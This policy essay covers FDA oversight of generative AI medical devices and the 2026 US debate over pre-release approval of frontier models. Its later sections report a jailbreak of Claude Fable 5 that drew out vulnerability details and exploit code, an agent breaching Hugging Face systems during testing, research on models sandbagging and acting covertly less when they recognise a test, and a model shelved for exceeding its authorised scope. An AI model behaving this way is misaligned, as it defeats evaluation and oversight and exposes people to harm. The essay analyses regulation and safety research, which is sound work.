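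The drafting tool advises a specialist who can see the same X-ray, which lowers its risk. But if both the specialist and the tool miss a collapsed lung, the patient could die. A single report can also fall in two places on the grid, because "There is an 8 mm nodule" gives information while "repeat the scan in three months" directs an action. If a hospital let emergency doctors read the drafts overnight, before a radiologist had checked them, the same text would become much riskier.

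Covington notes that the grid does not show which software counts as a medical device, what evidence would be needed for each position, or how the positions match the existing Classes I to III. A maker could place its product on the grid today and still not know whether it needs a trial.

### The exam: benchmarking

Benchmarking means testing the software on a fixed, reusable set of cases without involving patients. The FDA would test the finished product rather than the language model inside it, because instructions, reference documents and safety filters can all change what the model writes. A maker could not rely on the model's medical exam score alone.

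The agency describes ten areas to test and would choose among them depending on the product. The right-hand column of this table shows how six of them apply to the drafting tool.

| What the FDA would test | What the drafting tool should do |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Put a collapsed lung first and mark it as urgent |
| Staying within its scope | Decline to report on an X-ray of the abdomen |
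| Handling uncertainty | Say when a blurred image can't settle the question |
| Measurement | Give the nodule's size correctly, in the right units |
| Robustness | Report the same findings when it reads an X-ray five times |
| Performance in subgroups | Work as well for women as for men, and for old as for young |

The other areas are clinical knowledge, information gathering, communication and, for software that plans and carries out several steps, safe action. The last area would apply if the tool also booked the follow-up scan.

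Makers would fix the scope, scoring rules, judges and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). With a single average mark, good nodule measurements could offset missed collapsed lungs, so the safety tests need separate pass marks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, complains that the FDA has not explained how makers should set these criteria for software whose output varies, and argues that this question should have come first.

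A language model may have seen the questions and answers in a public test set during training. The FDA recognises this risk and asks whether independent bodies could keep secret test sets. A shared test would also let regulators and hospitals compare products, which they can't do if every maker writes its own.

Grading free text takes many hours of doctors' time, so the FDA is open to having another language model do it, as long as that judge is as independent of the software's maker and the developer of its underlying model as a human judge would have to be. Innolitics supports this and has proposed auditing the judge against acceptance rates above 95%. Such a high figure could mislead, and the useful measure is the share of faulty drafts the judge catches. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a judge that passed every draft would agree with the doctors 95% of the time but catch none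 of the faulty ones.

### Supervised practice: clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not predict how a product works with real users. It therefore describes a second step, clinical confirmation, with five methods in roughly ascending order of rigour:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the product on stored data from real patients. For the drafting tool, these would be old X-rays with a reliable final diagnosis.
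2. In a shadow deployment, the tool drafts reports on new X-rays but hides them from the radiologists.
3. Trained actors play patients. This suits a chatbot, but the drafting tool never talks to a patient.
4. Qualified clinicians judge the product's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing what produced it.
5. In a prospective study, which may be randomised, radiologists use the drafts in their work.

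The agency says that not every product would need a prospective study. For the drafting tool, however, the earlier methods would miss the main danger, which is that a radiologist who starts from a fluent draft may look less carefully at the X-ray. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA acknowledges that testers may sometimes need to assess the human and the AI as a team. A reader study that included some deliberately faulty drafts would measure this danger at modest cost. The Kano study suggests that expert grading of the written records alone could be misleading.

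There is often no single correct report, so the FDA suggests comparing the AI's output with the consensus of a panel or with a median clinician. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would otherwise get. The choice could decide the result, because a draft that is worse than a specialist's report may still be better than a junior doctor's judgment on a night shift. A maker that has proved only that its tool is better than the junior doctor should not sell it for work a specialist would otherwise do.

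The FDA also asks how large these studies should be. Suppose 4% of radiologists' unaided reports contain a significant error, and the maker wants to show that the rate with drafts is no more than one percentage point higher. If the drafts make no difference, the study needs about 6,000 X-rays in each group for an 80% chance of showing this, before allowing for differences among radiologists. A large hospital could manage that. For a dangerous error that occurs in 0.4% of reports, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the study needs about 63,000 X-rays in each group.

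### Monitoring in return for more uncertainty

Studies of that size are slow and expensive, so the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The agency describes three kinds of monitoring.

The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real outputs. Staff could watch for drift, such as a change in the patients or in image quality. The FDA asks whether software could do some of this supervision, and who would then check that software.

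Each method would miss some faults in the drafting tool. Repeating a benchmark shows whether the tool still handles the old cases, but not whether it can handle different-looking images from a new scanner. Sampling works well for common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, clinicians who review 500 drafts have about a 61% chance of seeing none. The hospital could also track how often radiologists correct the drafts, which takes very little effort. But a falling correction rate could mean that the drafts have improved or that the radiologists have stopped checking them, so the reviewers need to look at the X-rays too.

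Innolitics argues that the trade is good for everyone because a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and a small company may run out of money before it finishes a large study. These points are reasonable, but patients bear the added uncertainty until monitoring finds a problem. Evidence collected after release also protects patients only if a bad result leads someone to withdraw the product, and computer-aided detection for mammograms stayed in use for years after large studies had found little benefit.

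Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade in its guidance on approving other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. A version of the trade already exists in a pilot scheme called TEMPO. According to Innolitics, the scheme lets the company Limbic sell Unpacked, a generative AI product, without FDA authorisation, and Limbic will use data from real patients to support a later application.

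The trade looks safest when errors show up quickly and the first release is small. Suppose hospitals use the drafting tool on 50,000 X-rays a week, and reviewers take four weeks to discover a fault that affects one draft in 200. By then, 1,000 patients have had a faulty draft. If the first release had covered 2,000 X-rays a week and reviewers had checked just as many drafts, only 40 patients would have had one. Missed cancers would take much longer than four weeks to discover.

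### A confidential file on the underlying model

The company that makes the drafting tool may well rent its language model from a larger developer and know little about how that developer trained it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file", which the agency would consult when a company applied to sell a product built on the model. The file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results by patient group and the developer's promises to give notice of updates.

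The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. (Whether governments should approve the models themselves is a separate debate, which the next section covers.)

Under the arrangement, makers would not have to supply information they don't have. But the FDA says developers have "limited incentive to disclose" that information. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, and a file that lists known failures could be used against the developer in a lawsuit. Hospitals would also gain little directly, because they could not read the file. The promise to announce updates may be the most useful part, since the model may change soon after the file is written.

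### Change control plans

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows an exception. The maker submits the plan with its original application and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the listed changes without applying again. According to Covington, such plans first appeared in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them.

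A plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess them.
- A protocol for carrying them out, which sets out what data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The changes must keep the product within its intended use. For the drafting tool, a plan might work like this.

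| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on X-rays from a new make of scanner | Yes, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Rewording the instructions so that urgent findings come first | Probably, if the maker listed it |
| Drafting reports on CT scans as well | No, because this is a new intended use |
| Moving to the supplier's next model, with six months' notice | Perhaps, if the plan can describe the change closely enough |
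| An unannounced update by the supplier | Hardly, because the maker cannot test it before release |

Even for a planned change, pass criteria based only on average performance can miss cases that the update makes worse. The update to Transpara was better on average, but 24 interval cancers lost the top risk score. The maker of the drafting tool should also have to examine every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

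An unannounced update undermines each part of the plan, because the maker can't describe the change, assess its risks in advance or run the protocol before patients are affected. Even the description "the supplier's next model" gives little information, because a general-purpose model may improve at reading X-rays and get worse at following instructions in the same release. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency is asking how makers should detect and evaluate such updates. For changes in general, the agency is considering options that range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

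The simplest protection is a contract under which the supplier keeps the tested version available and gives notice before withdrawing it. In 2024 Innolitics also suggested rerunning a test every night. Suppose the drafting tool normally makes significant errors on 50 of 1,000 test X-rays, and the maker investigates if the count goes above 70. An update that doubled the errors to 100 would almost certainly trigger an investigation the first night, but one that raised them to 60 would do so only about one night in 12. The test also runs after the switch, so some patients would already have had reports from the new version.

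Lenz also points to a gap in the ordinary rules. They require a maker to retest a released product after changing its design, but generative AI may get worse without any distinct change that would trigger retesting.

### UpDoc: a language model around fixed rules

The FDA has already cleared at least one product that uses a language model. According to Innolitics, UpDoc received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The language model handles the conversation with the patient, while fixed rules that always give the same answer to the same input govern the medical decision.

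In an invented example of such a design, a patient with diabetes says that her blood sugar has been about 180 every morning this week. The language model picks out the number. The software then applies a rule, approved by her doctor, that adds two units of insulin if the morning reading stays above 130 for three days, and the model puts that instruction into plain words. The model never chooses a dose, but it could still do harm by recording 118 as 180, so the software should read the number back to her, and the rules should limit how much the dose can rise.

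UpDoc's clearance is evidence that a language model can pass an existing review process if its maker restricts what it does. It is weaker evidence that general-purpose AI could pass. Reviewers can inspect every rule in a fixed protocol and test the conversation on one narrow job. The 510(k) route also requires a comparable product already on sale, which would be hard to find for a system that made open-ended medical decisions.

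Confining the model is sensible engineering, and many useful products could work the same way. But it wouldn't suit the drafting tool, whose value lies in the medical text the model writes. If fixed rules determined every finding, the tool would be an ordinary detection program that reported its results in better prose. The FDA needs a new method for products like the drafting tool.

The clearance seems to conflict with press reports. After the discussion paper came out, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical devices on the market use generative AI "in a regulated way". The Medical Futurist made the broader claim that the FDA had authorised no device with a large language model, which is wrong if Innolitics describes UpDoc correctly. MedTech Dive's statement could still be true, because a company can have clearance for a product it does not yet sell. Its reporters also may not count a product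 whose medical decisions come from fixed rules. Limbic's Unpacked is consistent with the statement too, since it is sold without authorisation.

### How far the comparison with doctors holds

An exam for doctors works partly because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can work out why a patient is short of breath can almost certainly tell left from right and remember what she wrote two lines earlier, so examiners don't need to test those things. They also don't check whether her diagnosis changes when the symptoms are presented in a different order.

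A model's abilities don't go together as predictably as a doctor's, so a high score is weaker evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. GPT-4 scored 92% on the written cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues. In Kano, where health workers wrote up their own patients, about a third of the suggestions from another OpenAI model led away from the treating physician's plan. The tasks and the models differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but a hospital that had seen only the exam result would have expected better. The FDA would also test some of what human examiners can ignore, including repeated runs, paraphrased questions and long conversations. These tests help find failures that someone has anticipated, but they may miss others.

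A model's errors also spread differently from a doctor's. If two doctors each miss 10% of a certain kind of fracture and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those fractures will get past both. In practice the figure is higher, because hard cases are hard for both doctors. Two copies of the same model will miss nearly the same 10%. The pass mark should also be higher for a model, because a weak model that passes may write reports in a thousand hospitals, while a weak doctor endangers only her own patients.

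Supervised practice is different too. A trainee learns from each correction, so her supervisor can gradually step back. The drafting tool doesn't learn from a radiologist's edits unless the maker retrains it, so she has to keep checking indefinitely, and her attention may fade after months of good drafts. A doctor's licence also stays with the same person, whereas the tool keeps its name and authorisation even when the supplier replaces the model with one that may have different strengths and blind spots.

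Unlike a doctor, a model can complete a 10,000-case exam overnight and repeat it after every change.

Talk of licensing AI doctors also overstates the similarity, because a medical licence lets a doctor treat almost anything, whereas the FDA would assess one finished product for its intended use. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for two established steps, verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs). She is largely right about the structure, but the attempt to infer from a limited set of abilities how software will behave in untested cases is new, and the comparison with doctors is weakest there.

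### The comments and what has happened since

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers, device companies and others.

Groups representing providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for the model and its updates, which a hospital can't inspect. It is less convincing for monitoring, because the hospital knows what later happened to the patient and whether its radiologists still read the X-rays properly. A maker could run the tests and a hospital could supply the outcomes, but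 someone would have to require the hospital to supply them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of the underlying models, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the two axes of risk but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that does not legally count as a device.

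The dispute over whether the FDA needs new rules predates the paper. In January 2025 the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed also opposed monitoring duties for every product in an earlier consultation on AI devices. If device makers still hold that view, they may welcome lighter requirements before release but resist the monitoring that would justify them.

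Commentators disagree about how much the FDA could do without Congress. Lenz believes the paper's ideas for testing before release fit existing procedures, but its ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. According to the Mondaq article on the paper's terminology, the approach as a whole would almost certainly require changes to the law. If Lenz is right, the FDA could relax its requirements for release before it could enforce the monitoring meant to compensate for relaxing them.

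Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, has since released a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would also divide responsibility for health AI between the FDA and the office that oversees health information technology. Comments on the draft are due by 1 December 2026.

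Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the agency aims to issue formal guidance, with a general document on generative AI and narrower ones on difficult topics. By early November it had apparently published neither. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance only years later. Until the new guidance is issued, the agency will have to judge products such as the drafting tools from Cognita and Aidoc one at a time, and those decisions may set the standard first.

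## Approval before release for frontier models: the 2026 US debate

The FDA reviews finished products, each for a stated use. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies argued about whether to require approval earlier, before a developer could release a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time). By early December Congress had passed no such requirement. But the government had set up a voluntary testing scheme, and it had used a power meant for controlling exports to force a leading model off the market for almost three weeks.

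The dispute is mostly about cyberattacks and weapons, not professional advice. But tools for doctors and lawyers use the same models, so blocking or suspending a model could affect every product built on it.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary scheme

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order on new AI models. He said models that might create security weaknesses would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The concern was Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

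Technology companies and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump called off one draft an hour before he was due to sign it because he thought it might slow innovation, Tech Policy Press reported, although testing was voluntary even in that draft. He signed an order on 2 June.

The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks officials to set up a scheme with three main features:

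- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark.
- Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government together select the partners who get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

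The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), instead described the vetting as taking place before public release.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing. This clause limits what officials can do under the order but doesn't affect the government's other powers, one of which it used ten days later. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as saying that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, which overstates the clause.

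### Why Claude Fable 5 was suspended

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

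The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, the suspension took little away from attackers. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted.

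Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), which is a much vaguer standard than a safety test.

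In some ways this resembled a medical device recall. Someone reported a fault in a product already in use, and the maker withdrew it, repaired it with a software update and put it back on sale. Anthropic described the order as a recall. Makers start most device recalls themselves, but here the government acted first, using export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of those powers in this way. Nobody had published a standard that Fable had failed, or one that it had to meet to return.

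Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. This argument benefits the company, but it is hard to answer without an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is.

The suspension would have forced any company whose medical or legal tool ran on Fable to switch to another model overnight, with no time to repeat its tests. Even after Fable returned, requests that the new classifier blocked went to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a tool tested on Fable might sometimes give another model's answers.

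### Who would test, and who could say no

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes giving the government formal power to stop or reverse the release of a frontier model if tests show unacceptable risk. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government's power would come with safeguards against political favouritism.

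In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Formal rules could follow once the tests prove effective. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reported that the plan also covers foreign and open models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among its supporters, according to Fortune (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that within days the White House was reportedly reviewing a proposal also modelled on FINRA.

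The two plans are closer on testing than they look, because Amodei would accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the real disagreement is over whether the government alone should have the final say.

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make reviews mandatory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

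| Proposal | Who tests | Main dangers tested | Can anyone block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies | Cyberattacks | No |
| Amodei | A federal agency or authorised private testers | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Yes, the government |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body | Cyberattacks, biological dangers, deception | Not at first |
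| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |

None of these tests measures whether a model is useful. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, so all of the plans would require less than Hassett's comparison with drugs implied.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor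 can find that a company has broken its own rules, but a voluntary accord does not oblige the company to hold back a model.

The newest bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest because it would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Unlike the Senate draft, these three bills would not override stronger state laws.

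Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the chances of a law, but Trump can still veto one. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers both the scope and the timing of legislation uncertain. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

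### Four conditions for an approval system

Two years before these proposals, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether drug-style approval could work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes companies test a product and uses the results to decide whether they can go ahead. The regulator's veto also gives companies a reason to run the tests it requires. Drug companies, for example, pay for trials that meet the FDA's specifications because they cannot sell the drug otherwise.

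Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval before release works for drugs because certain conditions hold, and that frontier AI did not clearly meet them in 2024. Four of these are especially important, and the events of 2026 give some evidence on each.

An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a particular molecule, but companies can change a model's behaviour by training it further, connecting it to other software or altering its safeguards. Fable and Mythos were the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic repaired Fable by changing a classifier. A regulator would therefore have to approve the model together with its safeguards and decide which changes need a new review. The American AI Security Act requires a new review after "substantial modifications". If a new classifier counted as substantial, Anthropic might have had to wait up to 60 days to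 release a safety repair.

The threshold for review is also difficult to set. A limit based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses smaller models made dangerous by better design. The June order bases its limit on capability, which is more directly related to the danger, but a model then has to be tested before anyone knows whether it requires review.

Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often those harms occur. Carpenter and Ezell point out that with AI, nobody may be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Testers can attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), but they tend to try attacks they have already imagined. Similarly, regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

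Before Fable's release, Anthropic, government testers and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. This testing cannot give an upper limit on risk as the Kenyan trial did, because that limit holds only if later patients resemble those in the trial, whereas attackers deliberately search for the one request that works. Thousands of failed attempts are therefore little evidence that the next will fail.

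The argument over Fable also showed that experts had no common scale for rating the jailbreaks they found. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. These scores could help officials decide when to act, but they would not estimate the chance of an attack.

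**Observable development and testing.** A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people, so the agency knows about the trial. Carpenter and Ezell contrast banks, which had more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022, with AI developers, which often keep information about their models private. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres could report it, but the regulator would still need access to the company's test results. The June order lets the developer decide whether to grant that access. Mandatory access, as in the American AI Security Act, would remove much of this problem for developers the regulator already knows about.

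The Fable case showed that the US government can stop a large American company's model within hours. It has less control over foreign developers and over models that anyone can download. Anthropic said that other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the Amazon findings. A veto on release can still be worthwhile if the blocked model is well ahead of the alternatives, but it becomes less valuable as they catch up.

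Carpenter and Ezell saw enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks as the two greatest obstacles to approval before release, and considered measurement perhaps the more important. Later events support that ranking. Enforcement looks feasible against a handful of large American companies, and the Fable dispute was largely about how to judge the danger.

The researchers do not rule out approval, and suggest that AI regulation could develop gradually, as drug regulation did. In 1906 Congress let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on sale. Congress then required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. But the researchers warn that waiting for experience is a poor strategy if the first serious AI accident might be irreversible.

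### The case for approval, and the objections

The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, makes the strongest case for requiring approval before release. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), it argues that regulators have the most influence before a product goes on sale, because the company needs their approval to earn any money from it. Afterwards, a fine may be just another cost to the company, and the FDA has a weaker record of acting on products already in use. The history of mammography software fits this argument.

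The report also argues that requiring approval produces knowledge. Companies learned much of what they know about drugs because regulators demanded evidence. AI companies have little reason to publish similar evidence about their products, as the Stanford researchers found when they looked for error rates in legal software.

AI Now thinks FDA-style review suits a finished application better than the underlying model, because regulators cannot list every harm a general-purpose model might cause. For the model, it suggests looking at how regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It does not say whether the United States needs a new agency. Its position therefore only partly supports the approval requirements proposed in 2026.

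In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objects that a government with power over releases could punish companies it dislikes. He considers the risk especially high for AI because people use it to express ideas. For example, an agency annoyed by a model's answers about the president could demand another round of cybersecurity tests.

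Amodei would limit the government's power to block a release to four named dangers. Officials could then not openly ban a model on political grounds, but they could still delay one on a pretext. The deadline in the American AI Security Act is a better protection, since a developer can release its model if the government does not finish its review in time. However, the deadline could also let a dangerous model through if the NSA has too few staff, so Congress would have to weigh that risk against the risk of political delay.

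Londoño also warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. AI Now, which favours stronger regulation, accepts that FDA rules have made it harder for firms to compete, and that the fees companies pay for reviews give them influence over the agency. An industry-funded body like the one Hassabis proposes would be open to the same influence. A high threshold would spare small companies the cost of review, but the regulator would then oversee only a few very powerful ones.

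Another objection is that review would delay releases. A review of 30 to 60 days is short compared with the MASAI trial, which took almost five years, and it could take place during a company's own final tests. But a review that short can only look for dangers that show up quickly. It could not show whether a tool slowly erodes its users' skills or helps patients over several years.

Londoño nevertheless thinks the present arrangement may be worse than formal approval. He calls it "a licensing system in disguise", because companies that refuse voluntary tests could face retaliation, with no published standard and no clear way to appeal. He wants Congress to define the risks that matter and place limits on officials. Anthropic also wants a process set out in law, but it supports a power to block releases, while Londoño considers FDA-style approval a bad model for AI. The Fable case is good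 evidence for their shared complaint about procedure, but it does not show whether a well-designed approval requirement would do more good than harm.

### Harm before release

Requiring approval before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent (a program that can carry out a series of actions by itself) built on its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation of the agent's hacking ability and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

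Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. As written, the bill would probably not have covered the breach, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured tests.

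Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that developing AI carries risks even before release. A drug that fails in the laboratory usually stays there, but someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could act on outside systems if it has access to them. They raised the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres used for them.

Drug companies need permission before starting human trials, as well as before selling a drug. An equivalent rule for AI could require a developer to show that it can contain a model before testing the model's ability to attack computers. The rule would have to be light enough not to discourage these tests, because developers need them to find out what a model can do.

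Silent deployment in a hospital does not normally carry this danger, because the software cannot act on its output. A hospital that tested an agent able to order drugs or send messages would need to disable those functions first.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Carpenter and Ezell mentioned the concern that training might teach advanced models to behave well only during tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found experimental evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves.

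Researchers gave models simulated tasks in which they could secretly break a rule or hide information. In one, a model facing a chemistry test read in a document that developers would not release a model that scored too well, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers then altered that reasoning so that a model treated the same task either as a test or as real. Models acted covertly less often when they took the task for a test than when they took it for real.

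The experiment used artificial situations designed to tempt the models, so it cannot show how often they would deceive anyone in ordinary work. But it does show how a safety test could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model would act deceptively in 5% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests as tests and never deceives anyone in those. The tests would then find deception in only 1% of cases.

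Running an advisory AI tool silently on live cases offers some protection against the model behaving differently when tested, because it receives the same notes and questions as in normal use. Testers of dangerous capabilities cannot use this method, because they cannot give a model real targets to attack. People also behave differently when they know they are in a study, as the radiologists in Gur's mammography experiment did, but the radiologists were not trying to influence whether anyone would employ them.

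### A company that stopped its own release

Companies can also choose to hold back a model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For an AI agent, that could mean taking actions the user had not approved.

This is evidence that a test result can stop a release even when a company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But it is only one case, and it came two months after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. OpenAI also chose the tests and judged the results, so it could have decided differently if a rival had been about to release a better model. A legal requirement for approval before release would be most useful in that situation, because it would apply to the rival too.

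### Three places for a gate

Lawmakers could require approval for the model, the product built on it or the organisation that uses the product. Each requirement would catch different problems.

| Gate | What it can test | What it would miss | Existing US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities that many products would share | Quality of advice in a particular profession | Voluntary testing |
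| Product | Performance for a stated use, with typical users | Local patients, equipment and working habits | FDA review of medical devices; no equivalent for legal software |
| Organisation | Performance on its own cases and whether staff check the advice | Rare harms that only appear across many sites | Few specific rules for generative AI |

One advantage of reviewing models before release is that a single review covers every product built on a model. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testing each product separately would be wasteful, and attackers could go to the least careful vendor. But a doctor or lawyer would learn almost nothing about the quality of a model's advice from the tests in the 2026 proposals. The model in the Kano study would probably have been too weak to need a review, yet its advice often led away from the treating physician's plan. A model too good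 at hacking for general release might still be excellent at checking contracts.

When approval applies to a product, reviewers can test the advice itself, because the maker has to say who will use the product and for what. AI Now prefers approving products for the same reason. But the maker often knows little about the underlying model, so AI Now wants model developers to at least document their models and training data. The FDA's proposed confidential file would serve a similar purpose for medical devices.

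Even a well-tested product can fail at a particular site. No national review could have chosen one alert threshold to suit every hospital that used Epic's sepsis model. An organisation can find such problems by first running the product without showing staff its output, then watching how they respond once they can see it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that organisations deploying AI usually have less expertise than its developers and less access to information about the model. A large hospital might manage these checks, but a clinic or a two-person law firm would need much simpler ones.

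The number of checks also grows quickly. Suppose one model underlies 50 products, each product runs in 100 hospitals, and the developer updates the model four times a year. If every update had to pass checks at all three levels, there would be four model reviews, 200 product tests and 20,000 local checks each year. Expert reviewers could spend a month on each model review, but local checks would have to be mostly automatic, such as rerunning a few hundred old cases and looking at the answers that changed.

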